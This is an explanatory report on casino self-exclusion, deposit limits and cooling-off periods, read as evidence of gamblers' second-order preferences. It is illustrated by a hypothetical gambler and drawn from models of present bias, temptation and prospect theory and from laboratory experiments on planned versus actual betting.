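# Casino self-exclusion and precommitment as evidence of gamblers' second-order preferences

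## Self-exclusion, spending limits and second-order preferences

Self-exclusion is a gambler's own request that operators refuse them service, either for a set period or permanently. The gambler signs up at a casino desk or on a website, and the casino, or every company that consults a shared register, must then turn them away. Self-exclusion is a form of precommitment, which is any step a person takes now that restricts or penalises their own later choices. Other examples are capping how much one can pay into a betting account next week and leaving one's bank card at home before a night out.

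Long (2023), in *Theorising Gambling Self-Exclusion Agreements*, traces self-exclusion to an initiative of the gambling industry and observes that lawmakers and regulators around the world increasingly require operators to offer it. In *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, a review of 55 studies, Riley, Oakes and Lawn (2024) use the term third-party exclusion for a ban that a relative or an operator initiates without the gambler's agreement. Swiss casinos, for instance, must exclude customers who they believe are gambling beyond their means. Casinos refuse entry under both kinds of ban, but self-excluded customers asked for fewer options, and some later try to get those options back.

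### The tools

A self-exclusion ban can cover one venue, one company or a whole country. A gambler banned from only one casino can still go to another. Parke and Rigbye (2014), in *Self-Exclusion as a Gambling Harm Minimisation Measure in Great Britain*, reported unanimous agreement that being able to gamble elsewhere undermines self-exclusion, and they made schemes that cover several operators a priority.

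Britain now has such a scheme for each kind of gambling. The regulator's list, the Gambling Commission's *Free multi operator and national self-exclusion schemes*, has separate entries for websites, betting shops, casinos, bingo halls and arcades, so somebody who wants to stop altogether has to enrol several times. GAMSTOP handles the online part. One request to SENSE, the casino scheme, covers every casino in Great Britain, according to the brochure SENSE's *Do you want to take a break from visiting casinos?*

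Self-exclusion registers don't cover all gambling. Sweden has a single register, Spelpaus, which according to the Swedish Gambling Authority's *FAQ* covers online casinos, betting, bingo and lotteries, certain gambling machines, and registered gambling in shops and at racecourses. It doesn't cover over-the-counter scratch cards, bingo halls or casino games in restaurants. Australia's register, BetStop, applies to betting firms but not to the online casino games that companies offer there illegally.

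Gamblers who want a shorter pause can take a time-out. The Gambling Commission's *Remote time-out facility* rule requires British online operators to offer breaks of 24 hours, a week, a month, or another period the customer reasonably asks for, up to six weeks. The difference between a time-out and a ban is partly one of naming. Sweden offers a ten-day self-exclusion, while the shortest ban from GAMSTOP or SENSE lasts six months.

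Spending limits leave the gambling account open but restrict how the customer uses it. A deposit limit caps the money a customer can pay into the account in a given period. The Gambling Commission's *RTS 12*, a British technical standard, requires operators to offer daily, weekly and monthly deposit limits and to prompt each new customer to set one. The standard also describes three similar limits. Suppose a customer sets a limit of £100 a week. Under a deposit limit, she can pay in £100 that week, whatever she wins or withdraws. Under a net deposit limit, withdrawing £60 lets her pay in another £60. A loss limit counts stakes minus winnings, so she can bet more if she wins. A stake limit counts every pound she bets, including pounds she has just won. Since 30 September 2026, British operators may use the name "deposit limit" only for a limit on money paid in that ignores withdrawals, as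 the Gambling Commission's *Implementation extension for new deposit limit requirements* (2026) confirms, so the term may refer to a different cap in older British material. Some operators also offer time limits, which cap the length of play.

Customers can lower a spending limit more easily than they can raise it. In Britain, a decrease takes effect immediately, but an increase has to wait at least 24 hours, and the customer must then confirm that they still want it. This delay before a request to loosen a limit or end a ban takes effect is called a cooling-off period. A commitment is hard if a person cannot undo it when temptation comes, and soft if they can. A six-month ban on the Swedish register is hard, at least with the companies that consult it. A deposit limit with a one-day wait is softer, because it will usually outlast a temptation that lasts an evening but may not outlast one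 that lasts a weekend.

Blocking software runs on the gambler's own phone or computer, so it does not depend on an operator checking a list. *Voluntary self-exclusion approaches*, an overview from IAGR, the international association of gambling regulators, names Gamban, GamBlock and BetBlocker, which block gambling sites and advertising. The British charity GambleAware also describes a block on gambling payments, which customers arrange with their bank, and recommends combining the tools because each adds a layer of protection.

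### Anna's ban, from request to refusal

Anna, an invented gambler, has bet online on 180 of the last 200 evenings. After a heavy loss, she registers for a six-month ban. She tries to bet in the third week, and when the six months are up, she lets the ban lapse.

Suppose her register works as Sweden's does. On its website, she chooses a ban of 10 days, one month, three months, six months or "until you decide otherwise". She confirms the choice with her electronic ID, and the ban starts immediately. The service is free. The Swedish Gambling Authority advises people who self-exclude to log out of every gambling site and clear their browser's cookies, because companies check the register when a customer signs up or logs in, and an earlier session may still be open. Any money in her accounts remains hers, and she can ask each company to pay it out. If she has already paid for five weeks of lotto,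 her entry continues for those five weeks. Companies must also check the register before they send marketing, so the personal offers should stop.

In week three, Anna enters her details on a betting site, and the company finds her on the register. Some companies let self-excluded customers see their balance and history, but none may let them play. Nobody asks Anna whether she has changed her mind, and saying so would not help, because she can't replace her ban with one shorter than the time remaining. This is an attempt rather than a breach, because she did not do any of the gambling the ban was meant to prevent while it was in force.

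In a casino, staff do the same job. According to Rank's *Self Exclusion*, a page from the company that runs Britain's Grosvenor Casinos, the customer asks at reception and speaks briefly to a manager, who enters their name, address, date of birth and photograph in the SENSE database. The licensing code in the Gambling Commission's *Self exclusion* then requires operators to close the customer's accounts, return the funds, remove the name from marketing databases within two days, train staff to run the system, and remove excluded people they find gambling. A face is easier to miss than a login, and under SENSE casinos promise only their best endeavours. As a penalty, excluded players who gamble anyway receive no winnings and get no refund of their losses. A player who remembers this rule has much less reason to bet, because they can lose money but not collect winnings.

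Anna's last step, letting the ban lapse, is weak evidence of what she wants. A six-month ban in Sweden ends by itself. In the British online scheme, according to GAMSTOP's *History* page, a ban stays in place after the minimum period until the person calls to have it removed. If Anna did nothing, she would be free to bet in Sweden but still locked out in Britain.

### First-order, second-order and revealed preferences

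In philosophy, a preference is usually a comparison a person makes between two things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives it the form "A prefers X to Y". A first-order preference is about what to do. If Anna would rather bet tonight (*b*) than not bet (*n*), she has the first-order preference *b* ≻ *n*, where ≻ means "is preferred to".

A second-order preference is a preference about one's own preferences. Anna may wish that her desire to bet did not move her and that she preferred to spend the evening another way. In the same notation, she prefers having *n* ≻ *b* to having *b* ≻ *n*. She can wish this even on an evening when she has *b* ≻ *n*, just as a smoker can want a cigarette and wish she didn't. The vocabulary comes mostly from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whose 1971 definitions appear in lecture notes from Pomona College.

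The economics paper *Preference over preferences* gives the idea a more behavioural definition, on which preferring a preference means preferring to behave as if one held it. By that definition, Anna values willingly giving up the bet. A ban serves this wish rather badly, because she isn't giving up the bet willingly when the site blocks her.

Inferring a second-order preference from a gambler's request for a ban requires an argument. A woman who is saving for a flat may plan not to gamble until spring and have no opinion about her desires. Her plan concerns what she will do, so it is a first-order preference about later evenings. If she requests a ban, her request, taken at face value, also concerns what will happen, since she is asking operators to refuse her. One hypothesis about why she asked is that she wishes to be free of the desire to gamble.

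Revealed preference is the method of inferring what people want from what they choose. In the simplest version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, X counts as at least as good as Y for a person if they chose X from some set of options that also contained Y. X counts as strictly better if they also never chose Y from a set that contained X. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice and dropping mental states from the theory. Most economists did not go that far, but the method is appealing because choices are on record and researchers do not have to rely on people's accounts of their own minds.

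Anna's 200 evenings show how much interpretation even this method needs. She chose to bet on 180 of them and not to bet on 20. Read literally, the definition makes her indifferent, because she chose each option over the other at least once. To avoid this implausible conclusion, an observer could say that she probably prefers betting on most evenings, since she bets 90 per cent of the time, or that the 20 evenings differed in some way (she was ill, or payday was a week off). Both explanations need assumptions that her choices do not supply.

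### Two choices by one person

In Long's labels, the moment of the request is time 1 and the evening in week three is time 2. At time 1 Anna asks operators to refuse her at time 2, but when time 2 comes she asks to play. The old comparison is with Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens, and ordered them beforehand to ignore his pleas for release. Like the sailors, the operator has two conflicting instructions from the same person.

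Choice data alone do not settle which instruction to follow, because both are choices. Whether they contradict each other depends on how they are described. If the options are betting or not betting on that evening in week three, Anna chose not to bet at time 1 and chose to bet at time 2. That breaks the weak axiom of revealed preference, a basic consistency condition that forbids choosing X over Y on one occasion and Y over X on another unless the two are equally good. But the choices can also be described by the options she faced each time. At time 1 she was choosing which options to leave open, and at time 2 she was choosing what to do. Those are different menus, so her choices break no axiom, but the operator still has to decide whether to take the bet.

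If the later choice always wins, self-exclusion is impossible. But if the earlier choice always wins, a casino could, as Long points out, put a promise never to self-exclude in its terms and conditions and hold customers to it. Hardly anyone would accept that, so a defender of bans needs a better reason for siding with Anna at time 1 than that she chose first.

### Why Anna might have asked

A good deal depends on what the request meant, and her record fits at least five readings.

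- It was a considered wish. Anna had thought about her evenings and wanted not to be ruled by the desire to bet. The attempt in week three is then no surprise, since it is the event she was guarding against. This is the second-order reading.
- It was a passing reaction to the loss. A few days later she was her usual self, and her usual self bets. Guidance from the Gambling Commission leaves room for such cases on purpose: a customer who is certain should be able to self-exclude at once, without waiting to talk to trained staff. A delay would screen out some requests made in a temper, and would also lose people whose resolve is real but short-lived. Against this reading, Anna could have taken ten days and took six months, though somebody who has just lost a lot of money may well reach for the longer option.
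- She had corrected a belief about the odds. She used to think she could win in the long run, and the loss taught her otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates preference changes that come from new beliefs from those that come from new values, and here only the belief changed. The difficulty is that someone who no longer thinks a bet worth making can simply not make it. This reading has to explain why she wanted a lock, and also why she came back in week three.
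- Her family pressed her. Perhaps her partner found the bank statements. The ban then shows that Anna preferred peace at home to betting, which is a real preference, but the wish that she should stop may be mostly her partner's. On paper this is self-exclusion, and in substance it comes close to a third-party ban.
- She was angry with the operator. A customer who feels cheated over a payout may want to take her business away. A national register is a clumsy way to do it, because it shuts her out of the competitors as well, and in Sweden she could have excluded herself from the one company by contacting it.

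Self-excluders seem to vary widely in experience and motive. Riley and colleagues describe an analysis of one online platform by Catania and Griffiths, in which a fifth of self-excluders had been gambling online for less than 24 hours and half had held their accounts for under a week. Few of them can have had long experience with that site. Riley and colleagues take this to mean that people self-exclude for a range of reasons, and not always because of a gambling problem. That seems right, although a new account can belong to a long-time gambler who has just moved from another site.

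The readings can also be true together. A quarrel at home may finally make Anna think about her evenings, and a heavy loss may prompt a request she had been putting off for months. To tell the readings apart, an observer would need facts that her betting record does not contain, such as whether she would make the same request in a quiet week with no recent loss, and whether she was annoyed or relieved when the site refused her in week three.

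## Theories that explain why a gambler would want fewer options

In the simplest economic model of choice, losing an option never makes anyone better off. The model gives each option *x* a utility *u*(*x*), and a person picks the option with the highest one. A set of options, which economists call a menu, is then worth exactly as much as its best item:

*U*(*A*) = max *u*(*x*), where *x* runs over the menu *A*

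Suppose Anna rates an evening at home at 5 and an evening of betting at 0. She stays at home and gets 5 with or without a ban. If she rates betting at 8 instead, the ban reduces what she gets from 8 to 5. The ban doesn't make her better off in either case, because it removes either an option she would not have chosen or the one she would have.

Uncertainty makes the ban look worse. Dean's (2022) lecture notes, *Temptation and Self Control*, give a version of the model for people who do not yet know what they will want. They work out the value of the best option in each possible situation, then average those values by probability. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that friends will invite Anna to a night at the casino, which she would rate at 8, and that betting on any other night is worth 0 to her. Keeping the option is worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 8 = 5.3, and the ban is worth 5, so she should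 pay to avoid it. Strotz's (1955) *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, an early economic analysis of precommitment, similarly argued that people don't bind themselves more often because they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities and will pay to keep a choice open.

So anyone who gives up money, effort or flexibility to get a ban is probably not the person this model describes. A ban that required no sacrifice would be weaker evidence, because someone who never wants to bet is indifferent to a ban and might register for one on a whim. That explanation fits Anna less well, because she bet on 180 of 200 evenings. If those evenings show what she wants, she has given up something she would have chosen nine nights in ten.

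The argument has exceptions because it assumes that a ban changes only the gambler's options. A ban also stops the operators' marketing, and it may persuade a partner to stay or a relative to lend money. A gambler with consistent preferences could want it for those effects. She could also want it to avoid deciding every evening whether to gamble, if deciding takes effort. Or she might expect to be drunk on some evenings and make bets that she would consider mistakes by her own standards, whether drunk or sober.

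The standard model also has trouble explaining why people gamble. It usually assumes that each extra pound matters less to a person than the one before, and Barberis (2009), in *A Model of Casino Gambling*, points out that such a person turns down every bet that loses money on average. Economists can fix this by assuming that people also enjoy gambling itself. But if Anna enjoys gambling enough to accept the casino's odds, it is even less clear why she would pay to be without it.

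People sometimes choose fewer options, though less often than one might expect. In one experiment that Dean describes, 124 people chose between payment contracts for doing sums. Forty-three preferred a contract that left more targets open, and only seven preferred a restricted one. Across a longer list of studies that let participants remove some of their own options, an average of 45 per cent did so, with rates in single studies ranging from under 10 per cent to 93 per cent.

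### Present bias

Strotz traced the wish for fewer options to the way people discount the future. If the weight a person gives a pleasure depends on how far off it is, the weights shift as time passes, and a plan that was best on Monday may no longer be best on Friday. He showed that in his model only discounting at a constant rate per unit of time avoids this. With any other pattern, a person will usually depart from her own plans, even if everything turns out as she expected.

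The version that economists use most has two parameters. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), write a person's overall utility at time *t* as

*U*ₜ = δᵗ*u*ₜ + β(δᵗ⁺¹*u*ₜ₊₁ + … + δᵀ*u*_T)

Here *u*ₜ is how good period *t* is in itself, δ is ordinary discounting at a constant rate, and β reduces the weight of all future periods. A person is consistent over time if β = 1 and has what O'Donoghue and Rabin call present-biased preferences if β is below 1.

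Suppose a bet gives Anna 6 units of enjoyment immediately and a loss of 10 units the next day, with β = 0.5 and δ = 1. Not betting is worth 0. When the site is open, the bet is worth 6 − 0.5 × 10 = +1, so she bets. The day before, both the enjoyment and the loss are in the future, so the same bet is worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 10 = −2, and she prefers not to bet. Her information and her feelings about money and fun are the same on both days, and her preference changes only because the enjoyment has become immediate and is no longer discounted by β.

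With a cost of 10, her two evaluations conflict only about bets that give between 5 and 10. She plans to refuse any bet that gives less than 10, but then accepts any bet that gives more than 5. If a really good night out is worth 12, she plans to go and does.

The harm also has to come later than the fun. If Anna felt all of it immediately, the bet would be worth 6 − 10 = −4 when she made her choice, and she would refuse it. This assumption is slightly awkward for casino games, where the player knows within seconds that the stake is gone. It is more plausible if the harm is the unpaid bill or the quarrel at the end of the month.

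Cooling-off periods work very well in this model. When Anna considers tomorrow's bet, β multiplies both sides and drops out, so she sees only that 10 is more than 6. She wants tonight's bet but doesn't want to arrange one for tomorrow, so a one-day wait before a deposit limit rises is enough to stop her. The British rule that the customer must then confirm the increase adds little, because by then the bet is immediate again and she would say yes. The result holds only if the period she treats as "now" is no longer than the wait.

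Whether Anna asks for a ban depends on what she expects herself to do. O'Donoghue and Rabin compare a naive person, who believes her later self will share her present preferences, with a sophisticated person, who knows exactly what her later preferences will be. The day before the bet, a naive Anna thinks betting would be a bad idea and expects to think so tomorrow, so she sees no use for a ban. A sophisticated Anna expects to bet unless she is banned. She values the outcome at −2 without the ban and 0 with it, so she wants the ban. O'Donoghue and Rabin conclude that only sophisticated people would want to commit themselves to a smaller set of choices. They treat the two types as extremes and think most people have something of both.

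Being partly aware of a present bias may not help at all. Suppose Anna knows she has one but thinks her β is 0.7. She predicts that tomorrow the bet will look worth 6 − 7 = −1, so she expects to refuse it and doesn't register. She would foresee betting only if her estimate of β were below 0.6.

Registering also takes effort, and the effort comes before the bet it would prevent. Suppose the forms and the awkwardness amount to a loss of 3 for sophisticated Anna today. She won't register, because she puts the harm from the bet at only 2. Someone without present bias would put it at 4 and think the effort worthwhile. A gambler who completely understands her problem may therefore still not register.

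Being aware of one's own present bias can make things worse when there is no way to commit. Suppose Anna values any later reward at half its worth, and has a free-bet voucher that she can use once. It is worth 4 this week, 7 next week and 12 the week after. A consistent person would wait for the 12. If Anna is naive about her bias, she waits this week because she expects to get the 12, and half of 12 is more than 4. Next week she takes the 7, because it is more than half of 12. If Anna is sophisticated, she foresees that waiting would get her only the 7, which she values at 3.5 now, so she takes the 4 today. Knowing that she will give in later gives her a reason to give in now, which O'Donoghue and Rabin call unwinding. They find that when the reward is immediate, even a small present bias can do severe harm to sophisticated people, while the harm to naive people stays small.

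A lock would solve the voucher problem, and Strotz thought people would pay for one. He took his own salary in twelve monthly payments rather than nine, even though this lost him interest he could have used. He also expected people who bind themselves to regret it later, at least temporarily, because otherwise they wouldn't have needed to. Anna's attempt to bet in week three is that sort of regret. A person without a lock can still do what Strotz called consistent planning, which means ruling out every plan she knows she won't follow and choosing the best of the rest.

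### Temptation that costs something to resist

O'Donoghue and Rabin describe commitment devices as "smoking guns", behaviour that no time-consistent preferences can explain. Two years later, Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, explained it with preferences that stay the same throughout. They dropped the assumption that only the chosen option matters. In their model, an option can make a person worse off just by being available:

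*U*(*A*) = max [*u*(*x*) + *v*(*x*)] − max *v*(*y*), where *x* and *y* both run over the menu *A*

The function *u* ranks the options as the person would if she could commit to one in advance, and *v* measures how tempting each option is. From a menu, she picks the option with the highest *u* + *v*. The model then subtracts the *v* of the most tempting option from that total to get the menu's value to her. If she picks something less tempting, the self-control this requires lowers that value by the difference in *v* between the two options.

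Suppose that for Anna, staying at home has *u* = 5 and *v* = 0, and betting has *u* = 0 and *v* = 4. With both options open, *u* + *v* is 5 for staying at home and 4 for betting, so she stays at home. Her utility is 5 − 4 = 1, because resisting the temptation to bet lowers it by 4. A ban removes the temptation and raises her utility to 5, even though she doesn't bet in either case. An observer who saw only her betting account would find no bets and conclude that she had no use for a ban.

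If the temptation rises from 4 to 6, betting scores 6 and staying at home scores 5, so Anna bets. Her utility is 6 − 6 = 0, and the ban would still give her 5. The ban is therefore worth 4 to her when she resists and 5 when she gives in. Under present bias, by contrast, a sophisticated gambler with β = 0.5 who expects to turn the bet down gets the same result with or without a ban, and so has no reason to ask for one.

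In an experiment that Dean summarises, Toussaert looked for people who want a temptation banned even though they expect to resist it. She asked 120 participants to do a very dull job, watching a number on a screen and reporting it when prompted, for $2 per correct answer. The temptation was to read a stranger's account of an incredible event, which meant giving up one of the five paid prompts. Before starting, participants ranked three situations: no story, the story for certain, and a free choice. Forty-three of them, or 36 per cent, put no story first, the free choice second and the story last, which is the ranking that Gul and Pesendorfer's model predicts for someone who resists temptation but finds it an effort. Only one of the 43 guessed that a person with the same ranking would read the story if given the choice. When Toussaert also took into account what people would pay for the options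 they ranked higher, the group fell to 28. That is still a good number of people who wanted to remove an option they didn't expect to use, but giving up a story is very different from giving up gambling.

In this formula, only the most tempting item on the menu counts, so if Anna has three equally tempting betting sites and bans herself from two, her utility stays at 1. She benefits only when she is banned from the third as well. If a national register bars her from all three and leaves her only scratch cards, with a temptation of 1, her utility is 4. This would explain why gamblers care so much about whether a scheme covers every operator, but the formula seems too strict, because two sites that send her offers all evening are surely harder to live with than one.

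The strictness comes from an assumption that Gul and Pesendorfer call set betweenness. If one menu is at least as good as another, the two combined must be no better than the first and no worse than the second. They note that temptations may add up, which could make the combined menu worse than both. *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2008) argues that set betweenness rules out plausible and interesting kinds of temptation, and proposes weaker conditions. In Toussaert's data, eight participants violated set betweenness by ranking the free choice last, below having to read the story. Dean's notes label this pattern guilt. A gambler could have the same ranking, because losing money on a night when she could have stayed at home may feel worse than losing it on a night when she had no choice.

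A later paper, *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2002), applies the model to gambling. It supposes that a person is cautious in her commitment ranking and likes risk in her temptation ranking, and that only immediate consumption tempts her. For example, the risk in a bet might lower *u* by 3 on average and raise *v* by 5. If the casino pays out tonight, the total rises by 2, so she plays. If the same bet pays out next month, it doesn't tempt her, so only the loss of 3 counts and she declines. Gul and Pesendorfer suggest this may be why governments restrict casino games but leave people free to buy shares, which can be just as risky but pay later.

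Fudenberg and Levine (2011), in *Risk, Delay, and Convex Self-Control Costs*, develop a related model in which the effort of resisting rises faster than the temptation does. If the effort rises with the square of the temptation, resisting a temptation of 4 takes four times as much effort as resisting one of 2. A person in their model visits a bank, where nothing tempts her, and then a nightclub, where she is tempted to spend. Her best policy is to withdraw exactly the cash she wants to spend, so that she spends it all and has nothing to resist. This describes a deposit limit well. The commitment only has to last as long as her impulsive side looks ahead, which Fudenberg and Levine put at about a day, and a longer one would only reduce her flexibility. A six-month ban looks excessive by that standard, but somebody with a betting app on her phone may rarely have a moment when nothing tempts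 her, and could sensibly use one to settle the next six months.

A gambler may also feel tempted by future bets. *Commitment and Self-Control*, which studies a model in Gul and Pesendorfer's style, shows that such temptation can remove the demand for commitment. Suppose that the ban would raise Anna's utility from 1 to 5, but that the temptation of next week's bets adds 6 to the score for keeping her account open. Keeping it open then scores 1 + 6 = 7 and the ban scores 5, so she doesn't register. The fact that a gambler hasn't registered for a ban is therefore poor evidence that they have no problem with temptation.

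### Barberis's casino model

Barberis's gambler has neither a present bias nor a cost of resisting. Her plans change because her chances change while she plays. The model rests on cumulative prospect theory, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's account of how people judge risks. It has two parts. The value function turns a gain or loss of *x* dollars into a subjective value:

value(*x*) = *x*^α for gains, and −λ(−*x*)^α for losses

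With α below 1, each extra dollar won or lost matters less than the last. With λ above 1, losses hurt more than equal gains please. The weighting function turns a probability *P* into a decision weight:

*w*(*P*) = *P*^γ / (*P*^γ + (1 − *P*)^γ)^(1/γ)

This report uses γ for the weighting parameter, which Barberis calls δ, to avoid confusion with the discount factor. When γ is below 1, small chances of extreme results get more weight than their probability. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates were α = 0.88, λ = 2.25 and γ = 0.65. At γ = 0.65, a 1/32 chance gets a weight of about 0.093, three times its probability, and a 1/2 chance gets about 0.44. The gambler knows that the chance is 1 in 32, and the weight represents how much she likes or fears long shots.

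In the model, a casino offers a gambler up to five rounds of a $10 bet on a fair coin toss. She can leave after any round and must leave after the fifth. She cares only about her total winnings or losses when she leaves, which can range from a $50 gain to a $50 loss.

Suppose she has won four times and is $40 up. With α = 0.88, she values $30, $40 and $50 at 19.95, 25.69 and 31.27. Leaving is worth 25.69, while tossing again is worth 0.56 × 19.95 + 0.44 × 31.27, or about 24.9, so she leaves.

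Before the first toss, she would have planned the opposite. At that point, four straight wins have a probability of 1/16 and a weight of about 0.138, and five straight wins have a probability of 1/32 and a weight of about 0.093. Both plans leave her with at least $30 if she wins the first four, so only the extra value above $30 matters. Planning to stop at $40 adds 0.138 × 5.74, or about 0.79, while planning to toss again adds 0.093 × 11.32, or about 1.05. The last toss halves her chance of ending with more than $30, but it reduces the weight by only a third when she plans before the first toss, compared with more than half once she is $40 up. Barberis finds that the initial plan to toss again holds for almost all parameter values and the decision to leave at $40 holds for all of them.

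The reverse happens with losses. Before she starts, she gives too much weight to the small chance of losing $50, so she plans to stop well before that. But when she is $40 down, the last toss has an even chance of bringing her back to $30 down, and she takes it.

These reversals explain why someone who dislikes even bets would enter a casino that offers only even bets. With the values in Barberis's main example (α = 0.95, γ = 0.5 and λ = 1.5), a single $10 toss is worth about −1.6, so she would refuse it. But suppose she plans to play five rounds, leaving early only if she loses the first toss or her winnings fall back to zero. She then has a 16/32 chance of losing $10, 10/32 of breaking even, 2/32 of winning $10, 3/32 of winning $30 and 1/32 of winning $50. Her average winnings are still zero, but by Barberis's formulas the plan is worth about +3.0, because it turns a series of even bets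 into something like a lottery ticket.

Barberis defines a loss-exit plan as one in which the gambler, on average, stops sooner when she is losing than when she is winning. A gain-exit plan is the reverse. He worked out what three types of gambler would do under each of 8,000 combinations of parameter values.

| Type of gambler | Enters the casino in | What she does there |
|---|---|---|
| Naive: does not foresee her change of mind | 1,813 of 8,000 cases, 1,021 of them with a loss-exit plan | Plays gain-exit in every case |
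| Sophisticated, with no way to commit | 753 cases | Plays gain-exit, as she expected |
| Sophisticated, with a way to commit | The same 1,813 cases | Keeps to her first plan |

In the 1,021 cases, the naive gambler does roughly the opposite of what she planned: she stops once she has made some money and keeps going as long as she can when she is losing. With odds slightly against her, as in a real casino, she usually stays longer than the gambler who can commit, and so loses more. Barberis expected field evidence to show this gap between plans and play, and laboratory experiments have looked for it. At Tversky and Kahneman's median values, nobody enters a casino that offers only five rounds, but a naive gambler will enter one that offers 26 or more.

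The sophisticated gambler who can commit takes a small amount of cash to the casino and leaves her bank card at home. Online, she could get the same effect with a deposit limit. If she pays in $10 and can't pay in more, she has to stop if she loses it on the first toss, but she can keep playing with her winnings if she wins. A stake limit would suit her less because it could stop her during a winning run.

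A sophisticated gambler who can commit to a plan has no use for a complete ban, which would replace a visit worth +3.0 with 0. One who can't commit doesn't need a ban either, because she works out at the door how the evening would go and usually stays away without help. Barberis's model therefore explains spending limits much better than self-exclusion. To explain self-exclusion, one must add an assumption, such as that the gambler has learned from bad evenings but suspects she will soon be optimistic again. Barberis allows for a similar form of naivety, in which people know they will feel tempted but wrongly believe they will resist. He thinks they may take a long time to learn otherwise.

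In Barberis's model, casinos have little reason to offer commitment devices. In one worked example, serving a customer costs the casino 2, but a customer who keeps to her plan loses only 1.43 on average. The casino makes up the difference from naive customers, who stay longer than they planned. Barberis also says he is modelling ordinary gamblers, not the roughly 1 per cent with a gambling disorder, so the model may not fit many of the people who ask for bans.

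### What a ban reveals under each theory

If Anna has a present bias, her ban reveals two rankings of the same bet. The day before, she prefers not to bet, and on the night she prefers to bet. Both are first-order preferences, and she uses the ban to stop herself from acting on the later one. A sophisticated gambler has to predict her later preferences, but she doesn't have to wish they were different. She might wish this simply because she would then not bet. That is a second-order preference only in a thin sense, since the ban gives her everything she wanted from the change. Strotz compared a person's selves at different dates to different people, and he doubted that the idea of respecting a consumer's own choices had any meaning when those selves disagree. Which self deserves priority is a philosophical question that can't be settled with the formula.

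Gul and Pesendorfer see no conflict, because in their model one stable ranking covers both menus and actions. They argue that a man who commits never to smoke and later accepts an unexpected cigarette has not changed his preferences. By the same reasoning, Anna has not changed hers when she tries the site thinking it might be open, even though she would rather it were closed.

This is closer to a second-order preference. When the temptation to bet has a strength of 4, Anna stays at home with or without the ban, so the gain from 1 to 5 comes from no longer having to fight the urge. Someone who wants that seems to want something about her own desires. But she may want the urge to stop only as a person wants an itch to stop, without any view on whether she ought to feel the urge. The formula gives the same numbers for a woman who is ashamed of wanting to bet and for one who just finds the urge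 tiring.

In Barberis's model, a limit holds the gambler to a plan that appeals to her because she gives extra weight to a 1-in-32 chance of winning $50. The same weighting function produces both the plan and her later play, so it would be odd to call the plan her considered judgement and the later play a lapse. Barberis mentions in a footnote that one could read the earlier self as disapproving of her later preferences, which would be a second-order preference in the full sense. But the gambler in the model would commit to the same plan without any such disapproval, so her limit is not evidence of it.

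Anna's record isn't enough to choose between the first two theories. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that, with a finite number of options and no chance involved, a strong enough temptation in their model produces the same behaviour as present bias. Her attempt in week three suggests that she did not resist temptation that evening. The two theories differ over gamblers who ask for a ban even though they would not have bet without one, but those gamblers' betting accounts contain no bets to study.

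## Laboratory experiments on planned and actual gambling

A betting account records only what a gambler did. In a laboratory, researchers can also pay people to state a plan before they play, and can offer people a temptation they have just asked to avoid.

In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2025) compared how people planned to gamble with how they actually gambled. Their online experiments had 2,621 participants and mostly used one gamble, an even chance of doubling the stake or losing it. Each participant got one version of the task.

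| Treatment | What the participant decides | Took the first bet at 50 cents | Took the first bet at 10 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-Shot | Whether to bet once | 60.8% | 67.7% |
| Sequential | Whether to bet again after each result, for up to 26 rounds | 81.8% | 85.0% |
| Hard Plan | A gain limit and a loss limit before the first bet; play stops automatically at either | 94.9% | 93.5% |
| Soft Plan | The same two limits, but the participant may play on | not run | 92.6% |

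Heimer and colleagues recruited 295 people for the main experiment through Prolific, a website for finding research volunteers. Those in the longer versions got $13 to play with. The game had 26 rounds at 50 cents each, because a typical gambler in Barberis's casino model will enter only if she can play at least 26 rounds.

Most of the plans were loss-exit. In the Hard Plan treatment, 84.8 per cent of participants set a loss limit below their gain limit, 7.1 per cent did the reverse, and the rest set the two equal. The average gain limit was $7.88 and the average loss limit was $4.06, a ratio of about two to one. The average of participants' individual ratios was higher, at 3.4, because people with very low loss limits pulled it up.

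People who decided round by round did the opposite. The cleanest comparison comes just after the first bet, when only luck separates winners from losers. In the Sequential treatment, winners were 19 percentage points less likely than losers to continue. Under the plans, winners would have been 3 points more likely to continue, a difference that could be due to chance. One round later, winners were 27 points less likely than losers to continue in actual play, but 12 points more likely under the plans.

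Departing from the plans changed how often people won and how much, but not their average result, which is zero for any strategy in a fair game. The plans would have produced a loss 49 per cent of the time and a gain 40 per cent of the time, with a few large wins. Actual play produced a loss 36 per cent of the time and a gain 48 per cent of the time, but the large results were mostly losses. So it isn't obvious that people made their mistake while playing rather than while planning.

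Different people made the plans and the free choices. This avoids the risk that stating a plan changes how someone plays, but it can't show which individuals would have changed their minds.

Present bias doesn't explain the pattern. Heimer and colleagues simulated present-biased players who spend their money as soon as they stop, and these players refused the first bet because refusing let them spend the money immediately. A model like Barberis's fits much better. The reversal in this experiment therefore has a different cause from Anna's reversal, in which she wants to bet tonight and regrets the bill tomorrow.

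### Did people want to be bound?

At 50 cents a round, 95 per cent of participants accepted the first bet when the computer would enforce their limits, compared with 82 per cent when they were free to stop or continue. Heimer and colleagues take the difference as a sign that some participants expected to abandon their plans and gambled only because the computer would hold them to their limits.

The researchers also tested several other explanations. Telling participants that every strategy has an average result of zero left the entry rate unchanged, so a mistaken belief in a winning system is an unlikely cause. The Hard Plan task wasn't simpler, and participants rated it as more complex, if anything. The effort of making a plan didn't push people into using it, because just as many entered when they set their limits after the first round.

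The Soft Plan treatment makes the result harder to interpret. Its 149 participants set limits without knowing whether the computer would enforce them. They then learned that it would not, and 92.6 per cent still took the first bet, about the same share as when limits were enforced. Of those who later reached a limit, 80.7 per cent played on. In 56 per cent of the cases where participants reached a loss limit, they overrode it every time until the game ended.

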